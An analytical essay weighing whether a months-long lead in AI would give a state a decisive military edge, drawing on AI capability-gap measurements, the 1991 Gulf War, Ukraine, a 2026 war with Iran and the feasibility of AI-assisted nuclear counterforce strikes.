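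The sources were anonymous, the military didn't comment, and CNN couldn't establish which chatbot the analyst had used. People make such mistakes without AI too. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran, and inspectors found none aboard. But the chatbot made a weak guess look like a finished report, and officials told CNN that analysts have no single set of guidelines for using these tools. A force can install a new model in 30 days and still need much longer to learn when to believe it. If a leading state counts only the installation, it will underestimate its fielding time.

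### How far ahead the leader is

The timing also depends on the lead, meaning the time before a rival has AI as capable as the leader's present AI. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI put the average gap for the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in an estimate from the previous October.

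The gap between open and closed AI models may be different for hacking than for other skills, and hacking is the skill armed forces could use soonest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares each open model with closed models of similar skill and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

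The gap may not be closing for good. AISI warned that open models might not reproduce the big jump in hacking skill that two American models had made in April, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. In October Epoch AI estimated that the next version of GLM was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Chrome, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

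Stanford's AI Index called the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the points above, because the figure is a difference in scores, and a small difference can represent many months of work if scores are bunched together near the top.

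Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found almost twice as large a gap on private tests as on public ones, although poor hosting of the open models may explain part of the difference. Both countries may have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

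### How a lead shrinks or grows

A lead could end overnight if a rival stole the model's weights. Gilli and Gilli's argument gives little reason to expect the lead to survive such a theft, because a copied file works exactly as well as the original, whereas a copied jet engine never has. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have only that version. It would start to fall behind when the leader released the next one, unless it could steal again or improve its copy.

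A developer can copy a rival's model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. This is slower than stealing the model but requires no break-in. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged so far at hacking. This would make sense if the American models refuse the most dangerous requests, since a copier can't learn from answers it never receives. In mid-2026 Congress was considering two bipartisan bills, one against this kind of copying and one that would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries.

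The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some still get through. A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had relied at least partly on restricted chips. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the American lead at two to three months, down from more than a year, and treats that as a sign that the controls are failing. The shrinking lead is weak evidence of failure, because the lead might be even shorter without the controls.

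Chips matter even after a rival has built an equally good model, because they determine how many copies it can run. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though this is a crude measure of computing power because data centres vary greatly in size. If America could run ten times as many AI researchers as a rival with an equally good model, and research sped up with the square root of their number, American research would be about three times faster. China can offset part of this lead because it is building new electricity supply very quickly, and data centres need a great deal of electricity.

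A short lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI starts making research four times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up too, it is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is four times as large. The calendar lead grows only if something holds the rival back, such as a shortage of chips or sabotage by the leader. If AI research starts to run out of easy discoveries, the gap in ability will shrink again.

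### Putting the times together

The leader fields a new weapon when its own fielding time is over. The rival has to wait until it has equally good AI, and then needs its own fielding time. So:

Period of fielded advantage = lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

The table uses a lead of six months, except where the rival steals the model at the start.

| Case | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Leader's period of advantage |
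|---|---|---|---|
| Equally slow | 3 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| Slower rival | 3 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Faster rival | 3 years | 2 years | None; the rival is 6 months ahead |
| Stolen model, equally slow | 3 years | 3 years | None |
| Cyber tools | 1 week | 1 week | 6 months |

Armed forces take years to absorb AI, but if both sides take equally long, a lead of a few months survives, as the first row shows. The Cipher Brief's article on the Pentagon was therefore wrong to infer from the delay that such a lead is "effectively meaningless" in military terms. A difference in speed matters far more, since two extra years of bureaucracy on either side would outweigh the whole lead. That would put the United States at a disadvantage if Chinese factories and officials do move faster.

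Six months is a short time to use a new weapon, though. Production would have only just begun, so at 2,000 interceptors a year the leader would have about a thousand before its rival started to receive its own. But the leader's weapons could be much better if research were moving very fast. Six months of research at ten times the old pace would equal five years of ordinary progress, while at 1.9 times, METR's estimate for AI research at Anthropic, it would equal a little under one year.

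The rival can react while the leader is fielding its first new weapon. If the leader is six months ahead in AI and needs three years to field the weapon, the rival will have equally good AI for two and a half years before the weapon enters service. The rival could build a countermeasure rather than copy the weapon. If it learns what is coming and can build the countermeasure in two years, it will have it ready six months before the weapon is. Secrecy would make this harder, but large factories and missile tests are difficult to hide from satellites.

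The rival gets almost no such time with cyber tools, because the leader can use them within days of getting the AI that makes them. The leader could spend the whole six months attacking networks whose defenders have only the older model.

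## What a technological gap decides in conventional war

Aschenbrenner's main evidence in *Situational Awareness* that better weapons win wars is the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition bombed for more than five weeks and then attacked on the ground. It stopped about 100 hours later, having freed Kuwait and wrecked much of the Iraqi army. He cites losses of 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years and credits the victory to guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

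The Coalition's losses were as low as he says, and Wikipedia's *Gulf War* attributes 145 of the 292 deaths to causes other than enemy action. His comparison of the two sides' numbers is more misleading. He writes that the Coalition barely matched the Iraqis, and on paper Iraq had over a million soldiers and 5,500 tanks against the Coalition's some 950,000 soldiers and 3,113 tanks. But only about 600,000 of those Iraqis were supposed to be in Kuwait, and the real number was much lower. Biddle (1996) concluded in *Victory Misunderstood* that the Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole.

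The figure of 20 to 30 years also leaves out a lot of variation. Iraq's elite Republican Guard drove T-72 tanks, a Soviet design from the early 1970s that was only about a dozen years older than the American M1A1. Many other Iraqi units had tanks designed in the 1950s. Even at ten times the old pace of research, the leading state would need more than two years to open a 20-year gap, but its lead in AI may be only six months.

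### Why the Coalition lost so few soldiers

Stephen Biddle, a specialist in land warfare, wanted to explain why the Coalition lost so few troops in the 1991 Gulf War, rather than why it won. By his count, it lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its lopsided 1967 victory. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition losses was three times too high, and some official forecasts were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

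Bombing alone can't explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it and at least 600 of them fought back. Better tanks can't explain them either, because the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they mostly had M60A1s from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force playing T-72 crews, and the resident force almost always won.

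Biddle argues that modern weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard parked its tanks on the surface behind mounds of loose sand, which couldn't stop a shell and were visible for thousands of metres across the flat desert. A properly dug-in tank sits below ground level, where thermal sights can't detect it. The Guard also laid almost no mines and barely used its artillery, and its forward observers failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air raids, many crews had left their vehicles for shelters, and some crews apparently mistook American tank fire for another raid.

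On February 26, at a map line called 73 Easting, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Americans had destroyed 113 and had lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire. The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, later simulated the battle under different conditions, with about 70 American vehicles.

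| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought: Iraqis badly dug in and without warning | 2 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in but without warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned and well dug in | almost 50 |
| As fought, but Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| As fought, but Americans without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
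| As fought, but Americans in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis made no mistakes, the same American tanks and crews lost over 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Correcting only one of the two errors hardly helped them. Biddle's argument is therefore less comforting for lagging states than it first sounds, because an army facing such an opponent has to do nearly everything right, and many armies can't.

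Biddle's critics doubted that better technology and better troops were both necessary. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that either would have been enough. He pointed to Burqan, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi Al Batin, where he thought the M1A1's armour had made it nearly invulnerable. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that armies have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, and that storming prepared positions is much harder. He calculated that at least 76 T-72s at Wadi Al Batin had scored only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, yet had knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour on their sides and rear.

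Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts preferred to credit the Coalition's better picture of the battlefield, and complained that Biddle built his case on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation took up about eight of his forty pages. That reply is fair, but his most striking numbers do come from those eight pages, and nobody can check them by rerunning the real battle with competent Iraqi troops. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later agreed with Biddle on one important point. He judged air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and stressed that the American and British ground troops were far better trained than the Iraqis, as well as better equipped.

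### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple way to weigh quality against numbers. Suppose two forces have A and B units left. Each unit of the first force destroys enemy units at rate a, and each unit of the second does so at rate b. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so each side's fighting strength is its quality times the square of its number. Number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the enemy's quality to match it.

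If the two sides start with equal numbers and the better one, with q times the quality, fights until the other is gone, it loses this share of its force:

1 − √(1 − 1/q)

On these assumptions, a winner with twice its opponent's quality loses about 29 percent of its force. With ten times the quality it loses about 5 percent, and with a hundred times about 0.5 percent. Going from twice the quality to ten times saves the winner nearly a quarter of its force, while going from ten times to a hundred saves less than 5 percent.

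Lanchester's law treats quality as a fixed number, which is hard to reconcile with Biddle's simulations. If the 86 vehicles the Iraqis lost were roughly their whole simulated force, then by Lanchester's arithmetic an American vehicle was worth about 28 Iraqi ones in the battle as fought. It was worth about one when the Iraqis had been warned and had dug in properly, although neither side's equipment had changed.

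The law also applies only where every unit can find and shoot at every enemy. In a mountain pass or a city street, where only a few units meet at a time, strength is closer to quality times number, and a force facing three times its number needs only three times the quality to match it. The basic equations leave out surprise, reinforcements and surrender. They also assume that nobody runs out of ammunition, which proved a serious flaw in 2026.

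### Omdurman, Adwa and Kabul

On September 2, 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener faced roughly 50,000 fighters of the Mahdist state. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight, and around 10,000 of them died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men. Some Mahdist commanders had wanted to attack at night, when long-range guns would have been much less effective. Here too, the losing side had far worse weapons and made a serious mistake, though better tactics probably wouldn't have saved the Mahdists for long.

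Two years earlier, at Adwa in Ethiopia, an Italian army of about 17,000 with 56 guns had fought perhaps 100,000 Ethiopians under Emperor Menelik II. The Italian columns marched through the mountains at night with a poor map and lost contact with each other. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, and Italy had to recognise Ethiopia's independence. By Lanchester's law, the Italians would have needed about 35 times the quality of the Ethiopians to offset their numbers. Their actual advantage was far smaller, because Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles from Europeans, including the Italians. A state that lags in AI might likewise be able to buy much of the technology it can't invent itself.

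Winter-Levy's two examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan. American forces rarely lost a large engagement in Vietnam, but Saigon fell in April 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left. In Afghanistan, the United States and its local allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in late 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Such occupations fail partly because soldiers are expensive and voters want them home. Aschenbrenner imagines dictators policing their own people with millions of obedient robots. If a leader could do the same abroad, Afghanistan would be weaker evidence that an army can win battles and still fail to hold a country, though the robots would still have to identify insurgents.

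### Ukraine: cheap precision and short-lived advantages

Zagorodnyuk (2026) reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, and that drone units make up about 20 percent of its forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. He is a former Ukrainian defence minister, so he has some interest in presenting his country's methods as the future of war. Russia has launched almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night. Much of the Coalition's advantage in 1991 came from having accurate weapons when Iraq didn't. Such weapons were scarce and expensive then, but now a poor state can have millions of them.

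This has also made control of the air less useful. In 1991, a force that drove off the enemy's aircraft controlled the air. In Ukraine, an army can keep enemy jets away and still be unable to stop small drones flying a few dozen metres above its trenches, because stopping them takes different sensors and weapons.

AI has made some of the drones better. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but software can steer the last stretch of the flight without it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, reports that Russia has claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent for its Lancet drones, some of which use smuggled Nvidia modules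 to aim themselves. That figure may well be inflated, but Russia did field the technology despite heavy sanctions.

AI also speeds up the work of choosing targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven targeting software could do with about 20 people what had taken around 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This was in an exercise, where no real enemy was jamming the network or hiding from the sensors, but the hundredfold reduction in staff came from AI that is already old.

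New weapons in Ukraine don't keep their advantage for long. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that American Excalibur shells, which steer by satellite, hit their targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later the rate was 6 percent, because the Russians had learned to jam them. He said a new weapon there is at its most effective for about two weeks. Both armies have since used drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink on its long-range drones, which took away one of Russia's ways to steer them from afar.

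In Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly adapted first and neither has won. This suggests that armies with similar scientific ability can counter each other's inventions within weeks or months. The war is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion that CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* draws from it, that the first side to adapt gains an "often insurmountable" edge. A state whose AI produced new weapons faster than its rival could counter them would escape this pattern, but it would need to field a new design in quantity every few weeks, which is plausible for drone software and very hard for missiles.

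Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution also sees limits to how far drones can replace manoeuvre, the movement of forces to gain a better position (discussed in Laird, 2026, *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*). In Ukraine, millions of drones have made it extremely dangerous to advance but have done much less to help either side do so.

### Iran: control of the sky and empty magazines

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, was a better test of a large gap. American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran could not keep them out of its airspace, but it still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.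 In June the Iranian regime was still in place and tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil.

The number of strikes is weak evidence of how much AI helped, because the Coalition carried out around 40,000 in 1991 without it. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo suggests that faster analysis can also produce mistakes more quickly.

The American forces used up interceptors much faster than industry could make them. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that they fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in those 39 days, out of about 2,330. That is 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin made fewer than two a day in 2025, and its planned expansion would raise that only to between five and six. American forces also fired at least 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a third of the stock.

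Estimates for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot, are less consistent. CSIS estimated that the war had used between 190 and 290 of about 360 interceptors. But Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026) cited CSIS for a stockpile of 534 in December 2025, which would make the loss a much smaller share of the stockpile.

Fighting after the April ceasefire used up more US interceptors, Finley (2026) reported in late July in *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*. By then about 65 percent of the Patriot stock was gone, according to a CSIS estimate in Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026). In August an official described key stocks as "extremely low", though analysts told ABC News that the United States could still escalate to full-scale war with Iran (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely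 low', official says*, 2026).

A war with China would be different. In *US at risk of running out of missiles* (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026), Mark Cancian, one of the CSIS researchers, said it would take one to four years to refill the missile stocks and several more to expand them to the size they should be. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed.

This problem stems partly from the 1991 Gulf War. Zagorodnyuk explains that Western governments concluded from it that accurate weapons could replace large quantities of cruder ones, so they bought fewer and kept smaller reserves. But that war lasted only six weeks, against an enemy that made many serious mistakes. A technologically leading state that planned for a similar war could run out of its best weapons while its opponent was still firing.

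Iran is an imperfect test, because the United States never tried to invade it. The war shows how hard it is to use air power to force a government to give in, but it doesn't show that the Iranian army could have held off an American invasion.

### What these wars can say about superintelligence

Nobody has fought a war with superintelligence, so the value of this evidence depends on whether a smarter machine would have changed the result. It mostly wouldn't for interceptors until the leading state has robot factories, because better software can reduce wasted shots but can't increase the supply of missiles.

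The evidence about skill is less secure. In Biddle's analysis, competent defenders survive because an attacker can't see a tank dug in below ground level. A superintelligence might design a sensor that can. It might also find the tank by combining thousands of faint clues, such as wheel tracks and fuel deliveries, that a human staff wouldn't have time to piece together. Digging in would then no longer be enough to protect the tank. A superintelligence could also prevent the leading state's own mistakes, like the strung-out formation that raised American losses more than tenfold in the simulation.

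The lagging state would have AI too, even if its models were six months behind. Iraq's mistakes in 1991 were elementary, and a commercial model from 2026 could probably identify most of them from a photograph. An army with many basic faults may therefore gain more from mediocre AI than a well-trained army gains from the best AI. Its officers would still have to act on the advice, for example by making tired conscripts dig proper positions, and officers in a dictatorship don't always welcome correction.

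In his reply to Press, Biddle accepted that skill could not make up for every gap. He wrote that a hundred years of weapons development would certainly matter, and that "gross inferiority" would "surely have been disabling". He and Aschenbrenner could therefore agree about a leader with weapons from a century ahead. They disagree about gaps of five or ten years, which are more likely if the lead in AI is only a few months. In a war with a gap that size, training, numbers and stocks would probably still matter as much as the quality of the weapons.

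### What subnuclear dominance would allow

A leading state with subnuclear dominance could sink a lagging state's navy, ground its air force, cut off its sea trade and destroy its power stations, all while losing few lives. It could also wreck an army that massed for an invasion, which would make it a very valuable ally to a threatened neighbour. If the lagging state had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, the leading state could probably take its capital as well. American forces reached central Baghdad about three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003.

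Some governments would give in to the threat alone. Others would refuse, as Iran's did, and bombing might not change their minds. They could scatter cheap drones and missiles in garages and tunnels and keep firing them at the leader's bases, its allies and passing ships. To stop that, the leader might have to occupy the country, which would take many soldiers, or robots that nobody has built yet.

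A nuclear-armed rival could lose its navy and its outlying islands in the same way. Before going further, the leading state would have to be confident that it could find the rival's missiles and submarines, or stop whatever they launched.

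## Whether AI could find and destroy a nuclear arsenal first

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. To disarm a rival completely, Pimpale argues, the attacker must do six difficult things at almost the same moment. It must defeat launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. It must find and destroy the rival's missile submarines, its truck-mounted launchers and its silos. It must shoot down any missiles the rival still launches. Its leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Cold War planners expected even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout.

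Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has protected deterrence so far. He considers launch on warning the easiest of the six to defeat and the one where AI matters least, because existing weapons can arrive very quickly. Success at one task can also make up for partial failure at another. For example, an attacker with good missile defences could miss a few launchers and still succeed.

### The three largest arsenals

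The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700. Each had deployed a little over 1,700. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of Pimpale's article, cites Pentagon estimates that China's warhead count rose from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

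The three countries base their weapons differently. The United States has fourteen missile submarines (Hoover Institution, *Submarines*), and its only land-based intercontinental missile is the Minuteman III (Dodge 2025). *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) describes where each navy probably keeps its submarines.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in 2025 | about 3,700 | about 4,300 | about 600 |
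| Long-range land-based missiles | 400, all in silos | silos and trucks | silos and trucks |
| Missile submarines | 14 | about 12 | 6 |
| Likely patrol areas | open Atlantic and Pacific | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk | South China Sea, Yellow Sea |

In peacetime, most of these weapons are easy to find. The trucks are in their garrisons, the bombers are parked, and many of the submarines are in port, so only the few submarines at sea are in unknown places. Pimpale therefore thinks that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. In a crisis, the target would send its trucks onto the roads and more submarines to sea, which would make a strike much harder. But a leader would be most likely to consider a strike during a crisis, because few governments would start a nuclear war in peacetime just because conditions favored it.

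### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio waves, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening for them. Submarines are hard to hear because only low-pitched sound travels far, the sea is full of other noise, and builders have spent decades making them quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

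The United States was once much better at tracking submarines. From the 1960s it listened for Soviet submarines with underwater microphones in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which the boats had to cross to reach their patrol areas. Aircraft and attack submarines then followed up the detections. Pimpale quotes an American commander who said of the Soviet boats in the mid-1980s that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". But the Soviet Union built quieter submarines, and longer-range missiles allowed them to stay close to home. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States couldn't be sure of finding even China's noisier boats in a crisis.

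Better microphones don't solve the problem of finding submarines, because the difficulty is partly statistical. Stefanick, a specialist at the Brookings Institution, explains that making a detection system more sensitive helps it miss fewer submarines but also makes it mistake noise for a submarine more often. If a network tests a million sound samples an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine only once in 100,000 tests, it will raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps half a dozen submarines.

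The submarines also move. A ship that searches for a stationary object can sweep the area in strips and be certain of success by the end, but a submarine may slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. If both move at random, a standard formula gives the chance of finding the submarine as

1 − e^(−n)

where n is the area swept divided by the whole search area. A searcher that sweeps an area equal to the whole once has a 63 percent chance. It needs to do this three times to reach 95 percent and almost seven times to reach 99.9 percent, even with a sensor that never fails within its range. Then it has to keep following the submarine until the attack, while doing the same for all the others.

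AI would help the search for submarines most through statistical analysis. Winter-Levy describes the most plausible version as software that combines data from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite radar and intercepted signals, and picks out faint patterns that people would miss. He still expects the submarines to stay hidden. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) could improve detection. He called that improvement evolutionary and judged a real threat to missile submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely". Submarines may also be getting harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

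Pimpale expects more from satellites, because they can search whole oceans without a known starting point. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser systems can detect a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though they don't work through cloud, and neither method works through sea ice. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect wakes in certain conditions, but found no available evidence that it can reliably track submarines moving slowly at great depth, which is how missile submarines try to operate.

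Magnetic sensors are limited by range, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive can detect it only ten times as far away. Pimpale reports that a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 could detect a submarine 6 kilometres away. Covering ten million square kilometres of ocean would take almost 90,000 such detectors, and American submarines can hide in an area several times that size.

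He also suggests two ways around these limits. The first is to have underwater drones follow each submarine once somebody has found it, with AI giving them the judgement they now lack. The drones would still need a quiet power source that lasted for weeks, and a submarine could expose a drone by leading it past friendly sensors or warships. The second, more exotic one is to detect neutrinos, particles that every nuclear reactor emits and no shielding can block. Existing neutrino detectors can weigh thousands of tonnes, and he concedes that nobody knows whether a small enough one is physically possible.

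China is also working on ways to find submarines. Horowitz (2026) described its underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" initiative to an American congressional commission, but called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. China would have to search vast areas for American submarines. The United States knows roughly where Chinese and Russian submarines patrol, but would have to hunt them in shallow, defended waters close to its rivals' coasts. Stefanick thinks new sensors and drones will help the defender more in those waters, because they are easier to install and maintain near home.

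Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years rests partly on the assumption that the United States and its rivals will improve their technology in parallel. Pimpale rejects that assumption and imagines one side getting many years ahead. Pimpale estimates that a leader with a strong enough AI advantage could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while a new submarine would take five to seven. If AI compressed two decades of sensor research into a few years, Stefanick and Sanchez could be right about the technology but have the timing wrong. But a defender can respond before a new submarine is ready by sending its existing ones deeper, slowing them down, or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

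### Mobile launchers

In 1991, coalition aircraft controlled the air over Iraq and spent weeks hunting its truck-mounted Scud missiles in open desert. The US Air Force's official survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single launcher.

The sensors are much better now. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and even commercial ones can pick out a moving truck. Pimpale says that a satellite passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. The area in which a launcher might be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. If it can drive in any direction at 50 kilometres an hour, that area is about 2 square kilometres after one minute and about 2,000 after half an hour. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system for near-continuous tracking in 2028, and Pimpale thinks that the United States and China could both have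 continuous coverage by 2030.

AI would search images for mobile launchers. Winter-Levy agrees that it is well suited to this, since the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can read. China has also paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train the software on. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards everywhere the launcher could be, so a smaller search area reduces the number of warheads needed. But even a perfect location goes out of date while the weapon is in the air, because the launcher could drive another 8 kilometres in ten minutes.

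Pimpale and Lalwani (Winter-Levy's co-author) both draw on a study of mobile missiles by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They agree that the defender can cheaply hide its launchers in tunnels or under bridges, build decoys, and cover roads with metal mesh fine enough to block radar. Pimpale thinks a country could do this within months.

He doesn't think it would end the contest. Ordinary cameras can see through mesh, so the defender would have to add cloth. A laser that detects exhaust gas might then reveal a launcher under the cloth, and the defender would need sealed tunnels with ventilation. Each step costs more, until the trucks end up in something like the fixed network of shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The trucks would then lose their main advantage, which was that they were a cheap way to hide. But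 a government that feared losing its deterrent might still think a few hundred kilometres of tunnel worth the money.

### Silos and small warheads

The attacker knows where the silos are. The missiles' safety depends on concrete and steel, which protect them unless a warhead lands very close, and on how quickly their crews can launch them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this hardening no longer offers enough protection because weapons have become more accurate. They also argue that better sensors have undermined concealment, the other traditional way to keep an arsenal safe.

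Accuracy matters because the distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its power. A missile that lands twice as close needs an eighth of the power. A smaller bomb also kills fewer people nearby, and one that explodes high enough above the ground creates much less fallout. Pimpale, building on their work, estimates that if errors shrank to a few metres, a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He says that death toll would be within the range of wars that countries have been willing to start.

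That low estimate of deaths holds only if the attacker knows exactly where every target is. A small bomb can destroy a silo, but an attacker needs a large bomb or many small ones to hit a truck that could be anywhere within several square kilometres. The estimate also leaves out people in the attacker's own cities who would die in retaliation.

The two political scientists had made a similar argument before AI was advanced enough to matter to it. Mother Jones (2006) reported that they had modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it would destroy the whole Russian arsenal. Russia's early-warning network had decayed badly after the Soviet collapse. By Pimpale's account it has since recovered, with new satellites and a complete ring of radars, so the result is a poor guide to the present. It still shows that a large nuclear power can become more vulnerable through neglect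 alone.

The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* is more reassuring about American silos, calling them highly survivable against all but multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. The two views differ less than they seem to, because an attacker could send more than one warhead at each silo. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo and they failed independently, two would have a 96 percent chance. But sending two at each of America's 400 silo-based missiles would take 800 warheads, more than China's stockpile in 2025. Russia has enough warheads, and China may have enough by the 2030s.

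AI could improve guidance, but it adds less against silos than at sea, because the locations of silos are already known. Accuracy is also hard to monopolise. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, also by Lieber and Press, notes that it relies on widely available technology within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan.

### Command networks

An attacker would not need to destroy every weapon if it could stop the order to fire the rest. The American system for warning leaders and passing on their orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might find flaws in the system's software much faster than people can. Anthropic's Mythos models have already shown AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though he stresses that outsiders know little about the defences.

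Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. States run separate channels on different frequencies and different software, and keep many of the systems off the internet. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and destroying them would be harder than finding them. An intruder would need to stay inside the network for a long time, which risks discovery. The victim could reasonably take the intrusion as a sign that an attack was coming, and would then fix the flaw and put its forces on alert.

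Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if Britain has been destroyed. A system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, would allow Russia to retaliate even if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy says the system is designed to retaliate automatically once it detects that they are dead. Pimpale says it only passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, and cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous.

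Pimpale's conclusion is more modest than his title suggests. He thinks attacks on communications could delay retaliation from submarines and trucks, but that links to silos are hard to cut and a prepared country could quickly make its network more robust. Killing the leadership would give the attacker some time, but would also remove the people who could surrender. Both he and Winter-Levy therefore see an attack on command systems mainly as a way to gain more time to destroy the weapons.

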